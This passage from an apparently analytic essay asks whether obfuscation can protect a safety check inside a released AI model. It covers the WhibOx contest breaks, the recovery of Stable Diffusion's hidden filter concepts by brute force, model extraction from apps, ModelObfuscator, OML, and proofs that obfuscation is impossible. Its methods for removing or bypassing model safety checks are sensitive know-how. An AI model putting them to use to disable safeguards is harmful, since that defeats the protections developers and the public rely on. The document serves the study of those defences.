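In the 2017 contest, designers could submit programs from May 15 to August 31, and attacks continued until September 24. According to the results slides from ECRYPT-CSA (2017), the project that organized the contest, a program could have up to 50 MB of source code and had to run within one second using at most 20 MB of memory. An entry earned one point on its first day, two on its second and so on, and whoever broke it received its current score. Attackers therefore had some reason to delay submitting a finished attack while the score grew, although somebody else might submit first, so the survival times may slightly overstate how long entries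 resisted attack.

Attackers submitted 877 successful breaks, an average of more than nine per entry. Only 13 entries lasted 24 hours. The best five lasted 28, 12, 11, 10 and 8 days.

The result is less impressive than the total of 94 suggests. Alpírez Bock and Treff retested the entries in *Security Assessment of White-Box Design Submissions of the CHES 2017 CTF Challenge* and found that 37 were ordinary AES programs with no white-box protection. Another 13 used general code obfuscation or tables like Chow's. Fully automated DCA broke all 50. Automated fault analysis, which flips bits near the end of the calculation and compares the faulty outputs with the correct ones, broke 14 more. Twelve others needed some manual work. One entry that had lasted only 78 minutes in the contest needed a stronger form of DCA that ran for 16 hours. The other 17 resisted all these methods, but contestants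 had broken those too.

Alex Biryukov and Aleksei Udovenko of the University of Luxembourg designed the entry that lasted 28 days. It used several ordinary obfuscation methods, including a private machine, meaningless names and dummy operations. It also ran 4,096 AES calculations in parallel, only three of which used the real key. One team, Goubin, Paillier and colleagues, broke it and explained how in a 2018 talk, *How to Reveal the Secrets of an Obscure White-Box Implementation*. They found that its roughly 1,200 functions included many copies of only 20 different useful ones. By simulating the private machine, they turned the program into a circuit of about 600,000 elementary operations on bits, then removed more than half of these as redundant.

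The remaining bits were still masked. The team mapped how the values depended on each other and found clusters that seemed to belong to single steps of AES. One cluster had 34 outgoing bits. The team assumed that XORing some of these would give the real bit, and used a computer to find which ones. Fifty recorded runs gave 50 equations with 35 unknowns (one for each bit, plus a constant). A wrong key byte should satisfy the 15 extra equations by luck only about once in 33,000 tries. The correct byte gave a solution, and the team repeated this for other clusters.

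ECRYPT-CSA's slides describe the entry that lasted eight days as iO "with degraded parameters", meaning that its designers had weakened a provably secure type of scheme, presumably to meet the contest's limits. Its failure isn't evidence against iO, because a security proof doesn't cover parameters weaker than the ones it assumes.

The second WhibOx contest, in 2019, also used AES but now gave more points to small and fast programs. Three of the 27 entries, all by Biryukov and Udovenko, were still unbroken when it closed on August 21. They had submitted all three within a few days of the August 1 deadline, so the entries had faced only about three weeks of attacks. Attackers later broke all three, after a total of 51, 50 and 30 days according to Alpírez Bock and Treff.

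Goubin and colleagues broke all three, and their paper shows how much the designers had improved. The new entries combined ordinary masking with a second kind, which split a value x into shares a, b and c such that x = (a AND b) XOR c. An attacker could no longer find x by solving simple XOR equations. But whenever the program combined two masked values with AND, it had to combine each share of one with the shares of the other. By tracing which values were combined, the attackers could pick out a small group of related shares instead of searching the entire recording.

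One of the three entries seems to have run 256 copies of the cipher, with only one copy producing the real result for each input. Goubin and colleagues flipped individual bits until they found a place where only one copy affected the output, and so learned which copy to record. With 767 recorded runs, they recovered 7 of the 16 key bytes. A variation of the method gave them 8 more, and they found the last byte by trying every value.

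**2021.** The third contest switched to ECDSA, a standard method for digital signatures. The holder of a private key d signs messages, and anyone can verify the signatures using a matching public key. For each signature, the program chooses a fresh secret number k, called a nonce, and derives another number r from it. If e is a fixed-length fingerprint of the message, the signature consists of r and

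s = (e + r × d) / k

Signing two messages with the same k gives the private key away. Real ECDSA keeps only remainders after division by a very large number, but small numbers show the problem. Let d = 3, k = 2 and r = 5. A message with e = 1 gives s = (1 + 15) / 2 = 8, and one with e = 5 gives s = (5 + 15) / 2 = 10. An attacker who sees both signatures can calculate:

```
k = (5 - 1) / (10 - 8)    = 2
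d = (2 * 8 - 1) / 5       = 3
```

Programs normally avoid this by choosing k at random. A white-box program can't rely on that, because an attacker who controls the computer can supply the same "random" number every time. The program has to calculate k from the message in a way that looks random, and many designers did this badly. Barbu, Beullens and colleagues (2022), in *ECDSA White-Box Implementations*, tried about 33,000 carefully chosen inputs and found two with the same k in 60% of the entries. Methods that exploit subtler patterns in k worked on 72%. For 32%, logging the numbers that the program passed to a standard arithmetic library was enough.

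Attackers broke all 97 entries within 35 hours. The cryptocurrency wallet company Ledger later built a tool that alters random parts of a program and compares the faulty signatures with correct ones. It broke 84 of the entries in minutes without anyone looking at their code, according to Ledger's *Black-box attacks on white-box ECDSA* (2022). Barbu and colleagues, who include the designers of the two winning entries, report that automated attacks broke one of these entries, but breaking the other required manual reverse engineering.

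The fourth contest, in 2024, used ECDSA again, and the best entry lasted more than three times as long as the best one in 2021. According to the WhibOx scoreboard, the two best design teams also broke each other's best entries. One team was from IDEMIA, which makes secure identity and payment products, and the other was mostly from Germany's federal office for information security. The German team broke 46 of the 47 entries, and the rules barred it from attacking its own.

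### Applying the record to a safety check

In the contests, dozens of designers, including specialists from universities, industry and a government agency, failed to hide a key for even two months. This does not prove that every heuristic scheme must fail. Each attack exploited a particular weakness, such as a correlation, a badly chosen nonce or a group of related shares, and nobody has shown that every possible design contains such a weakness. The results also don't show whether newer approaches will fail, such as local mixing, which scrambles a circuit through many small random rewrites.

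Commercial products could be stronger than contest entries, because they don't have to meet the contest's limits on size and speed and their makers keep the designs secret. Goubin and colleagues accept that secrecy can make a product hard to break in practice, since known attacks on published designs may not work on it directly. But contest entrants were also free to keep their designs secret. Differential computation analysis (DCA) was effective largely because attackers didn't need to know the design. In *Haystack ciphers*, Charlès and Udovenko (2025) still find many protections vulnerable to such attacks. They blame the slow progress on defences on the lack of a clear security model, and propose one.

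A guarded model differs from a white-box cipher in ways that could help either side. AES is public, so an attacker knows which internal values to look for. If the developer has kept D private, an attacker can't predict its internal values, and DCA couldn't recover its learned numbers in the same way. But the attacker doesn't need those numbers, because a working copy of D is enough.

The 2019 contest tested something closer to removal. Its programs could encrypt but not decrypt, and WhibOx offered bonus points for decrypting a message, even without finding the key. The organizers' WhibOx (2019) results slides report that every successful decryption followed a complete break, so apparently nobody found a shortcut to decryption. But unlike SD, which contains all of D, those programs contained no decryption routine for an attacker to extract.

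The survival times also come from a period when people did most of the reverse engineering. The long-lived entries lasted partly because people had to clean up the code and work out the private machine by hand, and AI agents can now do much of that work. *CREBench* (2026), a test of language models on cryptographic programs, is too easy to show how much AI agents shorten these times, because its keys are far less well hidden than those in the strongest WhibOx entries. Its programs store their keys directly, split them into fragments or generate them from a recoverable starting number.

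### What a delay is worth to a game publisher

Denuvo is a copy-protection system that publishers add to PC games, and crackers try to remove it so that people can play without paying. The economist William Volckmann studied 86 Denuvo games released on the Steam store between September 2014 and December 2022, according to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024). He estimated how much revenue a game lost compared with what it would have earned if nobody had cracked it:

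| When crackers broke the protection | Estimated loss of total revenue |
|---|---|
| Release week | about 20% |
| 6 weeks after release | about 5% |
| 12 weeks after release | almost none |

Denuvo protects 15% of revenue on average, according to the study's abstract, quoted in The FPS Review's *Piracy Causes a 20% Drop in Game Revenue, Denuvo DRM Research Finds*. Volckmann sees little reason to keep Denuvo in a game for more than three months, and Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* reports that players dislike its technical side effects.

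These figures are rough. Volckmann had no sales data and used Steam reviews and player counts instead, as Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* notes. Crackers may also choose popular games first, which would make it harder to separate the effect of an early crack from other differences between games. Still, the estimates support the game developers who would be content with a few extra weeks without piracy, since they suggest that a protection lasting only twelve weeks would be a commercial success.

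### Delay and updates for a guarded model

Alpírez Bock and Treff argue similarly that if a white-box cryptography program can be expected to last several days, its maker can replace it before anyone breaks it. They add that the replacement should use a different design strategy, since otherwise the attacker's work on the old version would help with the new one.

Releasing new versions with new keys can work well for a payment app. Suppose attackers need four weeks to break each version, and the company releases a new one with a new key every two weeks. If its servers then stop accepting the old key, each key is useless by the time attackers extract it. Streaming services can do something similar for new films, although a stolen key may still unlock films that people have already downloaded.

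Suppose the developer of SD follows the same schedule. Attackers still break the first version after four weeks and extract D. By then the developer has published two more versions, but the extracted D still works, people can keep sharing it, and the developer can't cancel it as a payment company cancels a key. If every version contains the same D, updates may even help attackers, who can choose the version with the weakest protection.

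The developer could make SD contact a server before each use and not run if it is out of date. But this check is also inside the program, so an attacker can try to remove it along with A. The server requirement would be a real obstacle only if the server performed an essential part of the calculation, and then users would no longer have the complete model.

A delay could still help safety by giving other people time to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws that a model is good at finding. It could also be enough if someone else will soon release an equally capable model without a check, since D would then add little to what attackers could get anyway. In both cases the developer needs to know roughly how long the protection will last, but can't reliably estimate that for heuristic obfuscation. In the 2017 contest, entries under the same rules lasted anywhere from minutes to four weeks.

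## Concealed checks and protected models in released AI products

The keys hidden in the WhibOx programs were practically impossible to guess. In August 2022, Stability AI released an image generator, Stable Diffusion, with a safety filter that hid ordinary English words, which are much easier to guess.

The filter checks outputs, whereas A in SD checks inputs. After the model generates a picture from a user's description, the filter blacks out the picture if it is too close to any of 17 "sensitive concepts". Anyone could read the comparison code, but the concepts appeared only as long lists of numbers, and the developers had not documented what they stood for.

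Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out the design from the code. The filter relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture or a piece of text into an embedding, which here is a list of 768 numbers. OpenAI trained CLIP to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. The filter's developers ran 17 words and phrases through CLIP and released only the resulting embeddings. The filter then handles each new picture in three steps:

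1. CLIP computes the picture's embedding.
2. The filter compares this with each of the 17 stored embeddings using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction.
3. If the similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold, which is around 0.2, the user gets a black image.

Three more hidden embeddings make the filter slightly stricter when a picture resembles one of them.

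To recover the words, Rando and colleagues collected common English words, profanities, names of body parts and names of large Reddit forums. They ran these through the same version of CLIP and compared the results with the stored embeddings. A similarity of 1 meant they had found a concept. The computation took about a minute on a graphics card that anyone can rent cheaply. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and came close to the other two, with similarities of 0.93 and 0.95. After publishing, they learned that the plain list was already online in a repository that nobody had linked to the filter, and the list confirmed their results.

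All 17 concepts were sexual, and none covered violence or gore. A company that built a product on Stable Diffusion could easily have assumed that a "safety filter" covered those too. Rando and colleagues say the lack of documentation kept app developers from assessing the risks properly and adding their own filters.

### Why a hash can't hide a guessable word

Rando and colleagues compare the embeddings to hashes. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length, and nobody knows an efficient way to recover the input from the output of a good one. Websites store hashes of passwords for this reason.

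But an attacker can run the function forwards. Suppose the hidden concept is one word from a vocabulary of 50,000. The attacker hashes every word in the vocabulary and looks for the result that equals the stored value. At a million hashes per second, this takes a twentieth of a second. Longer phrases take more work:

| Hidden text | Possibilities | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 50,000 | 0.05 seconds |
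| 2 words | 2.5 billion | 42 minutes |
| 3 words | 125 trillion | 4 years |
| 4 words | 6.25 × 10^18 | 200,000 years |

The table assumes that every combination of words is equally likely. Real phrases are much easier to guess, because people choose words that belong together.

A stronger hash function wouldn't help, since the attack doesn't exploit any flaw in the function. Even if the function took a thousand times longer to compute, an attacker could still recover a single word in 50 seconds. A hashed value is hard to recover only when there are too many plausible inputs to try. Cryptographers can prove that a program hides a value only if the value is about as unpredictable as a good random password, and the concepts in a safety filter rarely are. If a chemistry model stored hashes of the compounds it must not discuss, an attacker could try 100 million compound names in under two minutes.

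CLIP embeddings hide even less than hashes do. Changing one letter of the input to a cryptographic hash function changes the output completely, so a wrong guess gives no hint of the right one. CLIP gives related phrases similar embeddings, which the filter needs in order to work. Rando and colleagues searched mainly for single words, but they guessed that one of the concepts was "explicit content" because "explicit" and "content" both scored high.

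### The argument for an open filter

The Stable Diffusion team told Rando and colleagues that it had hidden the words to limit users' exposure to explicit content. The researchers accept this as a valid reason but think the disadvantages outweigh it.

Secrecy prevents users from making sense of the filter's mistakes. In *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, Boykis describes asking for a picture of dolphins and getting a black square, with no way to tell which concept the dolphins had resembled. Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced the name with "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman". Secrecy also makes it hard to notice if somebody uses a "safety" list for censorship, which is one argument for letting outsiders inspect such checks.

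Rando and colleagues conclude that developers should make safety measures open and document them properly, publish known failures, and give outsiders a contact for reporting new ones. They cite the principle, from an 1883 work on military cryptography, that a system's security should not depend on keeping its components secret. Modern ciphers follow it by keeping only a random key secret. The Stable Diffusion filter had no key, so once its code was public, only the effort of guessing protected the words it screened for.

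Hiding the words also did not prevent the filter from being removed. Boykis notes that the version of the model people could download and run on their own hardware came without it.

### Apple's blinded list

A secret key can stop this kind of guessing. In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse among the photos people upload to iCloud. The matching would start on the user's device, so the device needed two parts, which Apple treated very differently: a program for hashing photos and a list of hashes to compare them with.

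The hashing program was called NeuralHash. It used a neural network with 1.8 million learned numbers to reduce a photo to 128 numbers, then used a fixed table of numbers, the hashing matrix, to turn these into a 96-bit hash (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021, *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*). Apple designed NeuralHash to give a photo the same hash after someone resizes or crops it.

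iClarified's *Apple's CSAM Photo Scanner Reverse Engineered, Algorithm Exists in iOS 14.3* (2021) quotes an announcement from the same month by someone using the name Asuhariet Ygvar, who had found NeuralHash in an existing version of iOS, "hidden under obfuscated class names". Ygvar extracted the network and rebuilt the whole program in Python. Apple replied that this version was not current and would not be used, according to AppleInsider's *Outdated Apple CSAM detection algorithm harvested from iOS 14.3*. Struppek and colleagues extracted the network and the hashing matrix from a Mac.

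Apple's design did not depend on keeping NeuralHash secret. In its security review of the plan, Apple (2021) points out that researchers could inspect the code to check its claims. Apple wanted to hide the list of hashes, which it planned to ship in encrypted form inside the operating system. Educated Guesswork explains that Apple would first *blind* each hash, or scramble it with a key that only Apple knows.

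In a simplified version of the calculation with small numbers, a listed photo might have the hash 5 and Apple's key might be 6. Apple raises 5 to the power 6, divides the result by 23 and keeps the remainder, 8. The list on the phone contains this remainder.

For each photo, the phone chooses a random number, say 3. It raises the list entry to the power 3 and uses the remainder to lock some information about the photo. It also raises the photo's own hash to the power 3 and sends that remainder to Apple. Apple's server raises what it receives to the power 6 and tries the result as a key:

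```
                    listed photo (hash 5)    other photo (hash 7)
phone locks with    8^3  ->  6               8^3  ->  6
phone sends         5^3  ->  10              7^3  ->  21
server tries        10^6 ->  6   (opens)     21^6 ->  18  (stays locked)
```

The server can open the first lock because both sides have raised 5 to the powers 3 and 6, in a different order. The phone never has the 6, so its owner can't blind a guess and compare it with the list. In this example the owner could try every possible key, but a real system uses numbers far too large for that. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes the full protocol and analyzes its security. The protocol includes a second lock that opens only after an account has enough matches, and Apple expected to start with a threshold of 30.

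In *A Review of the Cryptography Behind the Apple PSI System*, which Apple published, the cryptographer Benny Pinkas (2021) writes that a user who wanted to identify the photos on the list would have to break a construction based on elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman, a method of the same general kind as the example. Cryptographers consider this infeasible, and much of the internet's security also relies on elliptic curves. The list would therefore have had a proof of security, unlike the network, which had only misleading names to protect it.

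An attack exposed the network, but the blinded list probably never faced one. Apple postponed the launch in September 2021, as Fortune (2021) reported, and dropped the plan in December 2022. Its stated reasons concerned privacy, not a break in the cryptography. "Children can be protected without companies combing through personal data," it said in a statement quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos*. The case for the blinded list therefore rests on the proof and its hardness assumption, and the list has no record of withstanding real attacks.

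SD couldn't use this method unchanged, because Apple's design kept the phone from determining whether a photo matched and relied on a server to finish the comparison. A guarded model that works offline must contain everything needed to test an input and refuse it, so the program's owner can use it to test guesses about the criteria. Blinding also hides only the criteria and doesn't prevent someone from removing the check.

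### Models inside phone apps

Many companies that put neural networks in phone apps want to keep the whole network secret, usually because it cost a lot to train. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. In 602 of these (41%), the models had no encryption, so anyone could copy them out of the apps' files.

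The researchers then ran apps with encrypted models on their own phone and searched its memory for the decrypted models, as analysts do with encrypted strings. They used standard tools and describe the attack as unsophisticated. According to their summary, it worked on 66% of the protected apps. They also report that 18 different extracted models affected 347 apps, or 43% of all apps with protected models. The percentages probably differ because the researchers didn't test every protected app, but could tell from the files that other apps contained the same models.

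Some companies encrypted both the model and the code that used it, or encrypted the model several times, but Sun and colleagues still found these models decrypted in memory.

The study is old, and its percentages may not describe the apps of 2026. The weakness remains because a processor still needs usable numbers to run an ordinary network.

Some of these models were a kind of safety check. The most widely shared one, present in 81 apps, performed liveness detection, which checks that a real person is in front of the camera rather than a substitute such as a photograph. Only 22% of the encrypted models were unique to one app. When several companies buy the same check from a supplier, an attacker who extracts the model from one company's app can study it and use the results against the others.

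Sun and colleagues counted only encryption as protection. They knew that some apps obfuscated the descriptive text in their models, but pointed out that this may make a model harder to understand without preventing anyone from reusing it.

### Disguising the network itself

Obfuscating a neural network differs from obfuscating ordinary code because the network is mostly stored in a model file rather than in the program. The file typically lists the network's layers in order, with each layer's type, inputs, output size and weights. A general-purpose software library reads the file and does the arithmetic.

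Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023), in *ModelObfuscator*, built a tool that changes the file and the library together, so that the file becomes misleading but the library still computes the right answer. It works on models for TensorFlow Lite, Google's library for running networks on phones, and makes five changes:

1. *Renaming.* The tool replaces the name of each layer type with random letters, so a "Conv2D" layer might become "Tozwyu". Two layers of the same type get different names. The tool adds a copy of the layer's code to the library under each new name.
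2. *Parameter encapsulation.* It moves the weights out of the model file and into the library's compiled code. The file used to show a layer as a known formula with known weights, but now shows only an unknown function that takes an input and returns an output.
3. *Structure obfuscation.* It replaces the output sizes in the file with false ones, either random or all equal to the largest real size.
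4. *Shortcut injection.* It adds false connections between layers.
5. *Extra layers.* It adds layers that contribute nothing to the answer.

Here is a small invented example, in which the false entries have a star:

```
ORIGINAL
layer     input      output size       weights
Conv2D    photo      112 x 112 x 32    864 numbers
Pooling   Conv2D     32                none
Dense     Pooling    10                320 numbers

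OBFUSCATED
layer     input                       output size        weights
Tozwyu    photo                       112 x 112 x 32     not in file
Kelbra    Tozwyu                      112 x 112 x 32*    not in file
Ypxumu*   Tozwyu*                     112 x 112 x 32*    not in file
Wjjzwh    Kelbra, Tozwyu*, Ypxumu*    112 x 112 x 32*    not in file
```

The modified library ignores everything with a star. Zhou and colleagues tried the tool on ten models, including one that recognizes fruit and one that diagnoses skin cancer. On 1,000 random inputs, the obfuscated models gave exactly the same outputs as the originals. The costs were small:

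| Cost | Original | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for 1,000 inputs | 108.8 s | 110.2 s |
| Average memory use | 62.2 MB | 74.8 MB |
| Combined size of model and library | – | 3 to 60 MB larger |

The obfuscated models took about 1% more time and 20% more memory. Most of the extra size came from renaming, because the library needs a separate piece of code for every renamed layer.

To test the protection, Zhou and colleagues used three programs that convert models between formats, a method that reads the model's data from memory, and a method that searches the internet for a similar public model. Each worked on at least eight of the ten original models, but none worked on any model with all five changes.

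This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Renaming alone defeated the first four methods, which suggests that they failed because they relied on standard names, not because the information was inaccessible. Zhou and colleagues accept that an attacker could reverse engineer the modified library, which contains the weights. They expect this to take a lot of manual effort, and recommend protecting the library with ordinary code obfuscation. However, the best AI agents of 2026 often undo that kind of obfuscation.

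The tool would also do little to prevent removal if a developer used it on SD, because an attacker could take the obfuscated D and its special library and call both from another program.

### Tying a model to its owner's permission

Preventing this would require a D that doesn't work properly without the check. *OML* proposes something similar for companies that want people to run a model on their own computers but only with permission. The name stands for "open-access, monetizable and loyal", where "loyal" means that the model follows its owner's rules. In the ideal version, each use goes as follows:

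1. The user's computer calculates a fingerprint of the input and sends it to the owner.
2. If the owner agrees, it uses a secret key to turn the fingerprint into a permission that is valid only for that input.
3. The user runs the model on the input together with the permission. With a valid permission the answer is normal, and without one it is useless or much worse.

The fingerprint keeps the input private, so a hospital could use the model without sending patient records to anyone. This privacy is a drawback for a safety check, because an owner who sees only a fingerprint can turn away a customer but can't tell whether a picture has a person in it. To apply SD's rule, the owner would need to see the picture or trust another program to judge it.

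The simplest way to build such a model is to wrap an ordinary model in code that verifies the permission before calling it. SD uses the same design with a different check, and *OML* dismisses this approach because the verification is as easy to remove as SD's check.

The obfuscated version spreads the verification through the network instead. In a language model, for instance, the verification result could affect the numbers that scale the signals passing between layers. An invalid permission would spoil the calculation in many places, so removing a single branch would not disable the check. The owner would next shuffle the network's blocks, flatten the control flow and add dead code. These changes add almost no computing time and would be possible today.

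*OML* nevertheless gives this version its lowest rating for resistance to an attacker who has the file, and lists its basis as "security by obscurity". According to the paper, a skilled team will eventually break it. Protection is difficult partly because conventional obfuscation hides which path a program takes through its branches, while a neural network mostly does the same kinds of arithmetic for every input and so has fewer branches.

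There is probably a more specific weakness too. If valid permissions always produce the same scaling numbers, an attacker can obtain a few permissions legitimately, record the numbers, write them into the model permanently, and stop requesting permission. Spence and colleagues' key-folding method would fail on SD for a similar reason.

*OML* compares obfuscation with four alternatives:

| Method | Resistance if the attacker has the file | Extra computing | What it relies on |
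|---|---|---|---|
| Software obfuscation | low | negligible | obscurity |
| Secure hardware | strong | moderate | the chip maker |
| Fully homomorphic encryption | strong | very high | a hardness assumption |
| A mixture of these | partial | varies | each part used |
| Fingerprinting | partial | low | financial penalties |

Secure hardware decrypts and runs the model inside a sealed-off part of a processor, which even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) allows calculations on data that stays encrypted. The user would run an encrypted model and get an encrypted answer that only the model's owner could decrypt, so the model's owner would have to take part every time. *OML* estimates that FHE often makes a calculation 1,000 to 100,000 times slower.

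The version that *OML* built, OML 1.0, uses fingerprinting (unrelated to the input fingerprints above). Before releasing a model, the owner trains it to give particular answers to a set of secret questions. Companies that offer the model to the public pay a deposit and promise to get permission for every use. Inspectors then send the secret questions to these services. If a service gives the secret answer but has no record of permission, the company loses money from its deposit.

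A company that skips permission for a fraction α of its queries has a probability of (1 − α)^n of getting past n secret questions. If it skips 10%, its chance of getting past 50 questions is about 0.5%. In tests, a model with about 7 billion parameters could be given around 1,000 secret questions with almost no loss of quality. In models with up to 2,000 secret answers, at least half of the answers survived further training on ordinary data.

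This could work well against a business that wants to keep its deposit and has to answer questions from the public. Someone who runs D privately to study photographs of people has paid no deposit, and inspectors can't send them questions.

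## What can be proved about hiding a program completely

Almost none of the protections described so far came with a proof of security. The main exception was Apple's blinded list, which hid a list of values rather than a program. Since about 2000, cryptographers have shown that no obfuscator can completely hide every program, but that some very simple programs can be provably hidden.

### What a proof of security consists of

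A proof of security has three parts: a definition of what an attacker must be unable to do, an assumption that a particular problem is hard to solve, and a *reduction*, which turns any successful attack into a solution to that problem.

Asghar, Galbraith and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theory of Special-purpose Program Obfuscation*, work through a small example, a program that checks a password c:

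```
if x = c: accept
else:     refuse
```

Anyone who reads this code sees c. The obfuscated version instead stores a random number r and a hash of r and c together, where H is the hash function:

```
stored:  r  and  v = H(r, c)

if H(r, x) = v: accept
else:           refuse
```

The definition is a game between the developer and an attacker. The developer picks c at random from all strings of n bits, obfuscates the check and gives the result to the attacker, who wins by finding an input that the obfuscated check accepts. The obfuscator is secure if every efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of winning, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on as n grows. A chance of 1/2^n is negligible because each extra bit halves it.

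The hardness assumption is that nobody can efficiently invert H, that is, find an input whose hash equals a given random value y.

For the reduction, suppose that somebody has written a program called Crack that wins the game. A researcher who wants to invert H at y could use it as follows:

1. Choose a random r.
2. Write a password check that stores r and, in place of v, the value y.
3. Run Crack on this check.
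4. If Crack finds an accepted input x, then H(r, x) = y, so r and x together are the answer.

The researcher doesn't know a password for this check, but Crack can still work on it because it looks like any other obfuscated check. The proof works only if a reasonable share of these checks have a valid password. If H behaves like a random function, about 63% of them do.

So if H is hard to invert, Crack can't exist. Unlike any argument for heuristic obfuscation, this one holds whatever method Crack uses, whether that is a decompiler, a debugger, symbolic execution, an AI agent or something nobody has invented yet.

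A precise definition also makes bad obfuscators easy to expose. Asghar and colleagues give an example that stores r and c XOR r, and checks whether an input x satisfies x XOR r = c XOR r. If c is 1011 and r is 0110, the program contains 0110 and 1101. The attacker can XOR them to get 1011, which is c, and so wins the game every time.

### What a proof leaves out

The assumption could be false, because nobody has proved that any hash function is hard to invert. Cryptographers trust such assumptions mainly because many experts have tried to disprove them and failed. That evidence is weaker now that AI can find methods that people missed. In December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). According to *An AI-found attack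 on lattice cryptography* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI then explained that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but didn't name the affected systems.

The design or its proof may also contain a mistake. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to look for flaws in published cryptographic designs. They found eight that fail at the settings their designers stated or don't meet the claims their designers made. In each case the flaw was in what the designers had built on the hard problem, not in the problem itself. One design was a commitment scheme, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, but the commitment could be opened to show any message. Another was a voting protocol that failed to let voters under pressure hide how they had voted. A sound design can also fail if programmers implement it badly, as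 many entrants in the ECDSA contests did when they calculated the secret number k.

Finally, the definition may not match what the developer wants. The password proof assumes a random c, so it would not have helped Stable Diffusion's filter, which hid ordinary English words. The proof also covers only the secrecy of c, so attackers can still change "refuse" to "accept" in their own copy.

### Virtual black-box obfuscation

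Security is harder to define for a whole program than for one password. *Cryptographic obfuscation and 'unhackable' software* (2014) lists some of the difficulties, such as deciding what an attacker shouldn't learn and what it would mean to obfuscate a program that people can work out completely just by using it.

Virtual black-box obfuscation deals with both by requiring that whatever an attacker can efficiently compute from the obfuscated code, someone with only black-box access to the program could compute too. Barak (2016), in *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*, illustrates this with a program that contains its author's credit card number. No obfuscator can keep the number secret if the program outputs it whenever someone enters 0, but if the number appears only in a comment, which has no effect on the output, the obfuscated version must not reveal it.

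This would be ideal for SD, because a downloaded copy would reveal no more than a copy on a server that answers unlimited questions. An attacker who extracted D could find out, for example, whether D's description of a certain photo of a person includes the word "uniform". Someone with black-box access sees only "unacceptable scene", so extracting D would violate the definition. Obfuscation that met the definition would therefore prevent removal of the safety check as well as hide its criteria.

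Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a paper from 2001, make the idea precise. The obfuscated program must compute the same function as the original, and may be larger and slower only by a polynomial factor. There must also be a *simulator* for every efficient attacker. The attacker receives the obfuscated program and outputs one bit. The simulator is another efficient algorithm, which receives only the size of the original program P and black-box access to it, and has to output 1 almost exactly as often:

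```
p = chance that the attacker outputs 1, given Ob(P)
q = chance that the simulator outputs 1, given black-box access to P

required for every program P:   |p - q| is negligible
```

If a simulator can always match the attacker, having the code gave the attacker no advantage.

The definition allows the attacker only one bit of output because a stronger version, which allows any output, fails for functions that are hard to learn from examples. The attacker could output the obfuscated program itself, but nobody with only black-box access could write an equivalent program. Barak and colleagues chose the weakest reasonable definition to prove that even this one is impossible to meet.

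This result was not obvious in advance. Barak gives a ten-line program that prints "Hello world!" only if it finds an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes. To know whether it ever prints anything, a reader would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, a number theory problem from 1742. If ten lines can be this hard to understand, it seems plausible that an obfuscator could make any program just as hard.

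### Why no obfuscator can do this for every program

The proof begins with two small programs that share two secrets, a and b. Both are random strings of, say, 128 bits.

```
Vault(x):     if x = a, return b
              otherwise return 0

Tester(P):    run program P on input a
              if the result is b, return 1
              otherwise return 0
```

Vault is useless to anyone who doesn't know the input a. Tester takes a program as input and checks whether it returns b when given a. A third program, Empty, returns 0 for every input.

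Suppose an attacker has an obfuscated Tester and one other obfuscated program, and wants to know whether the other program is Vault or Empty. The attacker simply runs Tester on it:

```
Tester(obfuscated Vault)  =  1
Tester(obfuscated Empty)  =  0
```

(The second result would be 1 if b were all zeros, but the chance of this is 1 in 2^128.) The attacker has only copied one file into the input of another program, without reading or understanding any code. Obfuscation can't prevent this, because an obfuscated Vault still has to return b when its input is a.

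The simulator has to make the same distinction with only black-box access. It can send inputs to the unknown program, but it will see only zeros unless it guesses a. It can also send programs to Tester, but it has no copy of the unknown program's code, so it would have to write a program that returns b on input a without knowing either secret. Each try has a 1 in 2^128 chance of success, so even a billion billion tries would have a chance of only about 1 in 340 billion billion. The simulator therefore behaves almost identically in the two cases. Because the attacker does not, no simulator can match it, and the pair of programs has no virtual black-box obfuscation.

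The definition concerns a single program, so Barak and colleagues join the two:

```
Joint(choice, input):
    if choice = 0: return Vault(input)
    if choice = 1: return Tester(input)
```

An attacker who receives an obfuscated Joint makes two copies. In one they fix the choice at 0, which gives a working Vault, and in the other they fix it at 1, which gives a working Tester. They then run the second copy on the first. Vitalik Buterin's *Obfuscation* (2026) summarizes the idea as applying a program to its own code. (Tester has to give up after a set number of steps, in case somebody gives it a program that never stops. The limit on how much an obfuscator may slow a program down ensures that an obfuscated Vault finishes in time.)

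This proves the theorem for programs that accept inputs of any length, without any hardness assumption. Circuits take more work. A circuit is a fixed network of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of inputs, and a description of the whole circuit is too long to fit into those inputs. Barak and colleagues get around this by replacing Tester with a circuit that offers three services:

1. It gives out the bits of a in encrypted form.
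2. Given two encrypted bits and an operation such as AND, it returns the result, also encrypted.
3. Given a row of encrypted bits that decrypts to b, it returns a.

The attacker now goes through the obfuscated Vault gate by gate, using the second service to calculate each gate's result. This produces an encryption of b, Vault's output on input a. The attacker submits it to the third service and receives a. Someone with only black-box access can get the same encrypted bits but has no list of gates to follow.

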